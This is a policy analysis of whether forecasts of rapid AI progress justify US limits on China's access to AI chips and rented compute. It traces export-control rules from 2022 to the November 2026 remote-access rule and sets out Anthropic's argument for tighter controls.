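# Is advanced AI near enough to justify restricting access to computing power now?

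## What the thresholds are and what acting early means

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres that hold many thousands of them. Compute is the processing power these chips supply, both to train a model and to run it afterwards. The United States limits China's access to the best chips through export controls, which require a government licence before specified goods, software or technology go to certain countries or users. In November 2026 it also made it much harder for Chinese firms to rent such chips in third countries, as Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reported. The policy stems partly from ordinary military rivalry and partly from a forecast that AI will soon reach a threshold, a level of capability after which progress itself, or the balance of power between states, changes abruptly.

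In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note of 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds reduce the dispute over that forecast to whether full recursive self-improvement (RSI) would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. RSI is the use of AI to build better AI. Companies have done this for years in modest ways, for instance by having models write code, so Goujon and Reynolds treat RSI as a spectrum. "Full RSI" is the far end, where a model builds its successor with no human involvement. They think this is not yet possible but may be getting close.

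Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and many of Washington's China hawks expect a decisive lead. They say the United States has limited time to use its advantage in compute, and that delay in tightening controls gives some of that advantage away. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and his allies regard RSI as one more step in normal development. They argue that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips sooner, when it could have stayed dependent on American ones. Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for the option of a pause, Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* remarked that any market leader would like its competitors to stop, though it judged Anthropic's leaders sincere.

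### Several thresholds, possibly years apart

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so the term implies no fixed level of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions differ in what they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs at least as well as the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a given year can therefore be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

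Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. But Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calls it hypothetical and "not a given" in *The AI Balance of Power*.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes two degrees of it that matter for policy. In the first, AI systems do most of the work while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic believes it is heading there, and has already found that human review of code delays the rest of the work. In the second, full recursive self-improvement (RSI), people only oversee the work, and the pace of progress depends on how much compute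 the AI systems have and how fast they find more efficient methods. To get from the first to the second, AI systems would need to judge which experiments are worth running, and nobody knows whether present training methods can give them that judgement.

A decisive strategic advantage is a different kind of threshold because it describes a relation between states. One state is so much stronger than its rivals that it could impose its will on all of them. This requires somebody to turn a model's abilities into weapons, cyber-operations or industrial output that rivals cannot counter, so a model passing a test is not enough.

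These thresholds need not arrive together, and the sequence can stall at any point. Some forecasts do place them close together, with AGI leading to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, which Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes as a compounding loop in which each generation of AI designs the next. But models might take over coding long before they can do the rest of the job, such as negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised, an example from the Hindustan Times article. Rendall and colleagues allow that superintelligence might follow AGI slowly enough for societies to adapt. Anthropic expects that even full RSI would not immediately change how factories or markets work, since a more capable AI still cannot learn in a week what a drug does over decades.

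The last step, from superintelligence to decisive advantage, is the most speculative. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. In the latter case, many actors would become more dangerous without any of them gaining a decisive advantage.

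### Denying compute to rivals, and limiting it at home

Compute policy can target other countries or everyone, including a government's own companies. Barath Harithas sets out the reasoning for denying compute to other countries in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Export controls limit China's supply while industrial policy expands America's, with the aim of reaching AGI first. A second rationale is nonproliferation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recounts that the strategists Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang see restrictions on advanced chips as a way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

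Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advocates limits at home. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is less sure about limits. Its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends first specifying the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and encouraging a company to move resources out of the riskiest work only if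 it passes that point. These proposals restrict how a company uses its compute more than how much it may own.

The two policies depend on each other. Goujon and Reynolds observe that if full RSI is dangerous enough to call for speed limits, the United States can accept those limits only if something slows China as well. Denying China computing power would widen the American lead, giving the United States room to slow down at home. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before that slowdown could start. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". She also notes that one way to enlarge the lead is to advance American AI through RSI, which the speed limits are meant to restrain.

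The arguments in circulation therefore lean on different thresholds, and evidence about one threshold may say little about another:

| Argument | Threshold it depends on | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Deny China chips so that the United States reaches AGI first | AGI | Arriving first brings a lasting benefit |
| Tighten controls now, before the compute lead shrinks | Full RSI | Self-improvement is fast enough to make a lead of months decisive |
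| Stop a rival from dominating the world | Decisive strategic advantage, usually by way of superintelligence | The rival keeps control of its own AI and can defeat all defences |
| Slow one's own companies | Automated AI research, at some point short of full RSI | Risks grow faster than safeguards |
| Stop racing altogether | Superintelligence | Nobody can be confident of controlling it |

### Pre-emptive and preventive action

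Security studies distinguishes between pre-emptive and preventive action. A state acts pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to attack and moves first. It acts preventively when no attack is imminent but a rival is growing stronger, and it would rather confront that rival now than later from a weaker position. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before the reactor had started up, is a textbook case of prevention. A government that claims to be acting pre-emptively can point to things it has observed, such as troops massing at a border, while one acting preventively relies on a forecast.

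Writers on AI use both "preventive" and "preemptive" for much the same act. Rendall and colleagues discuss preventive war, in which a state attacks because it fears that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, also discusses this kind of war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls an attack on American data centres and chip plants "preemptive" if it is meant to stop a superintelligence project before completion.

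Whether an attack on a rival's AI project is preventive or pre-emptive depends on how close the project is to success. If success is a decade away, the attack is clearly preventive. If the rival's models are visibly rebuilding themselves and success is weeks away, there is at least a case for calling it pre-emptive, and Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk war then. Even so, the imminent event would be the rival crossing a threshold, and it might never attack anyone after that. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by deciding not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries, even if it had AI that could overwhelm them.

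A government can withdraw an export control that proves mistaken, so it may reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need for war. Chip controls are still preventive, because they work slowly. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, which will soften the effect of the new rules on them. Restrictions on rented chips can take effect sooner, because the data centre's owner can end the contract. But if a government waited to ban sales until a threshold was imminent, the ban would probably come too late to affect who crossed it. A government that wants to use a sales ban therefore has to act on a forecast.

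### The argument as a chain

Put in order, the threshold argument for restricting compute now makes six claims:

1. The threshold is near.
2. Crossing it changes the pace of AI progress or the balance of power.
3. Compute decides who crosses first.
4. Controls act in time.
5. The lead lasts.
6. The gain exceeds the cost.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks a related argument, about deterring superintelligence projects, into separate claims in the same way, so a critic has to say which claim fails. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents accept both the second and fifth claims. They believe that once AI does the research, human ability no longer limits progress, any gap between leader and follower keeps growing, and a small lead becomes impossible to close. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" reject the second claim. They expect AI to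 take over much human work, perhaps nearly all of it, without letting one state prevail over all the others, so the date of AGI hardly bears on the question for them.

The third claim is less obvious than it looks. Harithas argues that national totals of compute are misleading, because a country needs only enough in one place for one laboratory to keep up. He projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China, and better ones, but he judged that China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly sixteen times as much computing power as China, and that China's best models are about six months behind. That is a small lead for so large an advantage, though the podcast attributes it to American help, mainly chips, which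 would make compute more important than the short lag suggests.

Let *p* be the probability that the first five claims all hold. It equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, so one doubtful claim lowers *p* however likely the others are. If each claim has an 80 per cent probability given the ones before it, *p* is about 33 per cent; at 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent. The sixth claim is that *p* × *G* is greater than *C*, where *G* is the gain if all five claims hold and *C* is the cost, which the country bears whether or not they do. If *p* is 33 per cent, the gain has to be more than about three times the cost. These percentages are illustrative, and someone who assigns *G* an enormous value will accept a much smaller *p*.

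The claims are also not independent. Very fast self-improvement would support both the second and the fifth. The first and fourth are in tension, because the nearer the threshold is, the less time controls have to work. Someone who expects full RSI next year has the most urgent reason to tighten controls, even though a ban on chip sales is least likely to matter on that timeline.

### Reasons that need no threshold

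*G* includes only what a government gains if the threshold story is true. Some arguments for controls do not depend on that story. RAND (2026) distinguishes five races in AI, including the race to AGI and the race to benefit from AI in national military power. Segal describes China's programme of military-civil fusion, which speeds the transfer of technologies with both civilian and military uses, including AI, to the People's Liberation Army. AI can improve an army's targeting or logistics whether or not AGI ever arrives.

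Cyberattack is the most immediate case. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and that defenders now struggle to patch flaws as fast as the model finds them. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model of similar ability within months. Even a short delay would give defenders time to patch, which is useful even if AI never improves itself. AI could also enable repression without runaway progress. Anthropic lists the surveillance of whole populations among the harmful uses of AI in a future where humans still direct AI research.

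These reasons support a different kind of control. They set no deadline, and they make what a particular buyer will do with the chips matter as much as who trains the best model. They also change how much a month's lead matters. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". Without a threshold, a month's lead provides a month for patching and military preparation, which a government can weigh against lost sales much as it would for any other sensitive technology.

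## How US limits on AI chips came to rest on forecasts

The official reasons for American chip controls are mostly military, and a government could accept them without expecting AI to cross any particular threshold. But the design of the rules depends on forecasts about AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues them, had to choose what to measure and where to set the limits, and those choices depend on what it expects chips to make possible.

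### Counting chips to limit future models

Washington had been tightening semiconductor controls since 2018, and in October 2022 BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the stated aims are to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, and to curtail the computing and AI applications that depend on them. The 2022 rules targeted chip and supercomputer items that could help China modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

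Officials wanted to slow a rival army, and the historian Chris Miller argues that they focused on data-centre chips because they believed in scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors fall predictably as its developers increase its size, training data and compute. If that continues to hold, a government can limit what a rival's models will do in a few years by limiting the chips the rival buys now. Officials were relying on this forecast before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. But scaling laws predict steady improvement and do not imply that progress becomes abrupt at some level of compute, which the threshold argument requires.

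The technical limits fitted this belief. In 2022 BIS judged chips partly by interconnect speed, which is how fast they exchange data with other chips. This speed matters mainly when many chips work together, as when thousands train one model. In October 2023 BIS replaced this test with performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its area, so powerful chips with slow interconnects were no longer exempt. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from routing chips through them.

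The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again gave a military reason for its controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which aims to restrict "China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to ship advanced chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the companies themselves were located elsewhere. BIS restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

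The 2023 wording covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention a data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power to such an entity. Chinese companies could therefore apparently rent time on the best chips, although they could not lawfully buy them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

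### The Diffusion Rule and its retreat

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, was based on a more explicit view of AI. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the aim was to keep countries of concern from training advanced AI on chips sold abroad, while still letting them use the chips for purposes such as telecommunications and banking. The rule therefore tried to control where enough chips could accumulate to train advanced AI.

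The rule sorted countries into three groups, as described in Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Eighteen allies could import without limit. For Macau and 23 countries under US arms embargo, including China, BIS would refuse licences by default. Every other country received a default allocation of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), and could get up to twice that if its government made security commitments. American and allied companies that wanted a single authorisation to build data centres around the world had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

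TPP is the measure of chip power in US export rules. For one chip it is

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation).

The factor of two is needed because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because the bit length is halved. At that rating, the country allocation came to about 50,000 H100s.

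The rule also controlled models directly by requiring a licence to export the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. That figure is an estimate of where danger begins, so it is the closest thing to a threshold in any of these rules. However, it does not depend on self-improvement, and it would have applied no matter how far away AGI was.

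In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The administration objected that the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged relations with other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). None of these objections concerns how soon powerful AI will arrive. An official who expected AGI by 2027 could still have thought that the rule would drive friendly countries away from American suppliers.

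BIS was still concerned about rented compute. In the same announcement, it warned exporters that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes this warning as a policy statement, and it set no numerical limit.

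### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory, in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026, under which it would judge applications for chips of this class case by case.

The Federal Register (2026) text requires that sales to China not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers, and that a seller ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States. The chips must also be tested in the United States. Chinese importers have to screen their own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this condition accounts for data centres renting out their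 capacity.

The 50 per cent cap makes sense as a way to ensure that American companies always have at least twice as many H200s as Chinese companies, plus newer chips that China could not buy. But if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, the cap would have allowed 500,000 for China, ten times the Diffusion Rule's default allocation of equivalent chips for a country that was not under embargo. Someone who expected full RSI within two years, and thought compute would decide who got there first, would have had no reason to write such a rule. The cap fits Nvidia's view that sales keep China dependent on American chips.

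That view assumes that Beijing lets its companies buy the chips, but China itself blocked imports of the H200. For a time, Chinese policy restricted these chips more tightly than the American cap did.

Washington still had not replaced the Diffusion Rule. A Commerce Department plan from March 2026 would have tied the largest orders, of 200,000 or more top-end chips, to direct investment in American data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change*. This criterion was mainly commercial. The department withdrew the plan little more than a week later, after the AI industry objected.

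### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced the current rule on 15 November 2026 and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. It mainly targets remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre, often abroad, without possessing the chips.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives certain companies access to chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. The companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. There are no general licence exceptions, and BIS reviews each application case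 by case.

Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid asking. It must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

Several provisions are meant to prevent evasion. An operator cannot get around the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among sites, because the capacity of linked data centres is counted together. Data centres are linked if they share resources and workloads as one system, even if the connection is only digital. The limit also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre bought chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the rental as a new transfer that needs a licence.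 Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the control can also apply to a customer from a permitted country that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company.

Data centres that already exceeded the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the supplier reports them to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

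The rule also omits all data centres in the United States, since a chip installed there has never been exported. A Chinese company that rents capacity in Virginia therefore falls outside the new limit. This omission suggests that BIS mainly wanted to stop exported chips from serving buyers who could not have imported them, rather than to deny China all the compute that might help it reach a threshold.

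Exporters need a licence to send chips for any purpose to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on to prohibited users. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also list a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Other provisions make it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

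BIS also formally ended the Diffusion Rule. This removed the country groups and the control on model weights, although a separate order in June 2026 had dealt with access to Anthropic's models. The control on weights was the only limit in the rules that BIS had defined by how much compute went into a model.

### The reasons BIS gives, and "super intelligence"

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says it wants to keep companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It says that advances in cloud computing have made such evasion easier, and that the rule brings remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. The rule, as quoted by Holland & Knight, refers to preventing foreign actors from using advanced computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".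 Neither statement mentions AGI, a date, or models that build their successors. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The press release's phrase "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" is a new name for AI chips and servers, not a claim about a threshold. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported that Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use the new term for AI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, under which "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so an SI model may be quite ordinary. The wording is therefore no evidence that the US government expects superintelligence in the sense researchers use. Tom's Hardware warned in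 *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that the new usage could cause this confusion.

### What the limit can train

The rule's limit gives some indication of what BIS was trying to prevent. Twelve million TPP, divided by a bit length of 16, is a peak of 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. According to National Law Review, exceeding the limit takes 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

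Chips never run at their peak throughout a training run. With 40 per cent utilisation, a reasonable assumption for a well-managed run, they deliver 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the total is

3 × 10¹⁷ × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. A customer just below the limit could therefore do roughly a tenth of GPT-4's training in three months, and would need more than two years to do all of it. Using 8-bit numbers throughout would double the operations the customer could do in three months, to about a quarter of GPT-4's total.

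The same calculation for the Diffusion Rule's limits gives a different picture:

| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s | Operations in 90 days at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026: access for covered companies, per data centre or linked group | 12 million | 750 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Diffusion Rule: yearly shipments to one customer without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Diffusion Rule: default allocation for one country | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

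A country that used its whole default allocation to train one model could have passed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for controlled weights, in about two months. The Biden administration's country limit was thus of the same order as the training runs that worried the administration. A customer at the November limit would need more than ten years to reach that threshold.

BIS could have allowed ten times as much computing power and still caught any serious attempt by a Chinese company to train a frontier model on rented chips, so it did not draw its new line around frontier training, let alone AGI. In January 2025 the bureau had described 26.9 million TPP as too little to pose a significant national security risk, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The comparison is imperfect because that allowance was for yearly shipments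 to customers from countries not under embargo, but it is hard to argue that 750 chips had since become a strategic quantity.

The low limit makes more sense as a rule against evasion. A Chinese company has no allowance for buying these chips, so BIS had little reason to give it a large one for renting them. Besides training, a company can use 750 chips to run a finished model for many users, test new methods, or adapt an existing model, and a government that feared automated AI research might want to limit all of these uses. The limit is compatible with that fear, but BIS does not give it as a reason.

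As researchers find more efficient methods, companies will be able to train better models each year without exceeding the limit of 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. BIS will then have to lower the limit or accept that it restricts less.

### Megaspeed and the timing

Forecasts were only one influence on the November rule, and perhaps not the main one. Since late October, press reports had alleged ties between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). It faces allegations that it diverted some of them to China, which it denies. Huang resigned on 12 November, three days before BIS announced the rule.

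Commerce officials had also been criticized for not acting on Megaspeed, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics. BIS's announcement calls the rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which means the department did not write it alone or choose to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that unusual phrase as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to act.

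Officials were already preparing the rule in August, so the scandal cannot have been its origin. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports that one of the reasons then was Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had alleged that Moonshot trained it on Nvidia servers in Thailand using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. If he was right, Chinese companies were already using rented American chips to narrow the gap, and a government could object to that without holding any view on AGI.

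The scandal may have affected the rule's timing and perhaps its scope. According to earlier reports, the rule would cover only Nvidia's Blackwell generation and newer, and would exempt American-run data centres that blocked users in embargoed countries. The published rule also counts the older H100s and H200s, and its remote-access control has no such exemption. Officials have not publicly explained these differences, so it is unclear whether Megaspeed, Kimi K3 or a change of view about AI caused them.

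Trump's comments suggest no general turn towards denying access to chips. The day after the announcement, he defended sales of less advanced chips to other countries as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. By then his administration had restricted rentals of the H200 in Malaysia while still letting Chinese companies apply to own it. Renting and owning both require a licence, which BIS can refuse, but it is difficult to derive the two policies from any single forecast.

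### Uncertain authority and pending bills

The rule may not survive in its present form. Export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and BIS had long advised that it did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau now ties the restriction to the chips and to what their owners do with them after export. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports all of this.

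BIS now also says that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" has always covered a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable, and a data centre operator who relied on BIS's earlier advice may well challenge them in court.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the question by explicitly giving BIS power over access through cloud services. BIS lobbied for the bill, which weakens the claim that it already had that power. The bill has some support in both parties but had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November.

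Three other chip bills are pending. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, so that sellers and officials could detect diversion. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on the machines that make chips. Any of the four bills that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse.

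## The case for tightening access to compute now

Most people who want tighter controls think that the existing ones work as far as they reach. Their complaint is that Chinese companies have found ways around them, and that a gap which looks tolerable today will matter much more once AI does AI research. The main statements of this view are Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, and Amodei's essays. In its holders' terms, the argument runs:

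1. By about 2028 there will be AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center".
2. The states that lead in it will set its rules and could change the military balance. If the Chinese Communist Party leads, it could automate repression and dominate democracies.
3. Compute is the most important input to AI, and the democracies have far more of it.
4. As AI takes over AI research, more compute turns into better algorithms, and so into a durable lead.
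5. Chinese companies stay close only because they smuggle American chips, rent them abroad and distil American models. Washington can stop much of this.
6. A country can afford to slow its own companies, so that safety work catches up, only if it is well ahead or its rivals slow down too.

Therefore the United States and its allies should close these routes now, before automated research is well under way.

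The sixth premise can replace the fourth. Someone who doubts there will be runaway self-improvement but fears accidents or misuse still has a reason to want a lead that leaves time for caution.

### How the January 2025 forecast has fared

Amodei made an early version of the argument in January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just nearly matched the best American models at lower cost, and Amodei argued that this made export controls more important. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time.

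With 2026 almost over, Amodei does not claim that advanced AI has arrived. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he said in June that it could come within one to two years, which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In seventeen months, the middle of his range moved about a year later, and his wording weakened from "most likely" to "could". His original forecast may still come true in 2027, but a government that had planned for its earliest date would already have been wrong.

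The other half of Amodei's forecast depended on China being denied chips, which did not happen. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* estimates that China has AI chips of its own equivalent to around a million H100s and can rent almost a million more in South-East Asia. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had also approved the sale of about 880,000 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Those sales may not all have been completed, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping. China's closeness to the frontier is therefore weak evidence against this part of the forecast.

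### The compounding argument

Anthropic disputes some observers' prediction that a shortage of chips will force Chinese companies to find cleverer methods and so shrink the American lead. It argues that finding better algorithms itself takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. A company with more chips can test more ideas, and each improvement it finds lets it get more computing done with all its chips, including more experiments.

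Human researchers limit this loop. They have to think of the experiments and interpret the results, and a company with ten times as many chips does not have ten times as many researchers. Once AI systems do this work, the number of researchers also depends on compute, because a company can run as many copies as its chips allow.

Suppose an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and both start with equally good algorithms. If people do the research and both companies double the efficiency of their algorithms every year, the American advantage is still tenfold after two years. Now suppose research is automated, and the American company doubles its efficiency every four months while the Chinese company, which can run fewer AI researchers, does so every eight. Over two years the American company improves 64-fold and the Chinese company eightfold, so a tenfold advantage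 in chips becomes an eightyfold advantage in useful compute. This is why people who hold this view care more about the gap on the day automated research begins than about the same gap two years earlier. Whether research would speed up like this depends on growth models and measurements that are still in dispute.

The example also assumes that the American company can keep its improvements to itself. If its rival copies each one within weeks, the advantage falls back to tenfold. Chip controls alone therefore cannot secure a compounding lead, and Anthropic also wants measures against copying. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Chinese laboratories use distillation to make up for their compute deficit. Anthropic adds that distillation itself needs a minimum of compute, so fewer chips would also make copying harder.

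### Two scenarios for 2028

In Anthropic's good scenario, the United States has cut off China's access to smuggled chips and foreign data centres and disrupted its distillation of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China cannot match a model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies win few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and the United States has more influence over China on AI safety.

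The bad scenario could happen without a breakthrough in China. In it, Washington leaves open China's routes to American chips or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. The Chinese state adopts them faster than democracies adopt theirs, including in a cyber force that has entered more of America's infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap models on older chips in data centres across poorer countries. They can spare these chips because American ones help serve the Chinese market.

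This second scenario is close to the present. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Anthropic is therefore asking the government to create a lead that American companies do not currently have, which is harder than keeping one.

A rough calculation suggests how much of that lead controls could deliver. An Institute for Progress estimate reported by ChinaTalk holds that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation erases about half of this. Stopping distillation entirely would therefore bring the lead to the bottom of Anthropic's range. Hindustan Times' *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying* gives another of the institute's estimates, that smuggling and remote access together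 have roughly doubled the compute available to Chinese AI companies. Ending both might therefore double the American advantage to thirty-two times. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings and corresponds to 13 months, so each doubling adds a little over three months, and the lead would grow to about 16 months.

On the same scaling, a 24-month lead would require a roughly 170-fold advantage. No plausible enforcement of chip controls would produce that soon, so the upper half of Anthropic's range depends largely on compounding. A government that doubts premise 4 should expect a lead of little more than a year, even with perfect enforcement.

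### Why the window might close

Anthropic writes that 2026 will probably turn out to have been America's "breakaway opportunity", and the deadline comes from automated AI research. If such research multiplies whatever advantage exists when it starts, chips that reach China beforehand do lasting damage, and a later ban cannot take them back. That would be a reason to tighten access now even though Anthropic claims the gap in compute is widening, and a country that is pulling ahead can usually wait.

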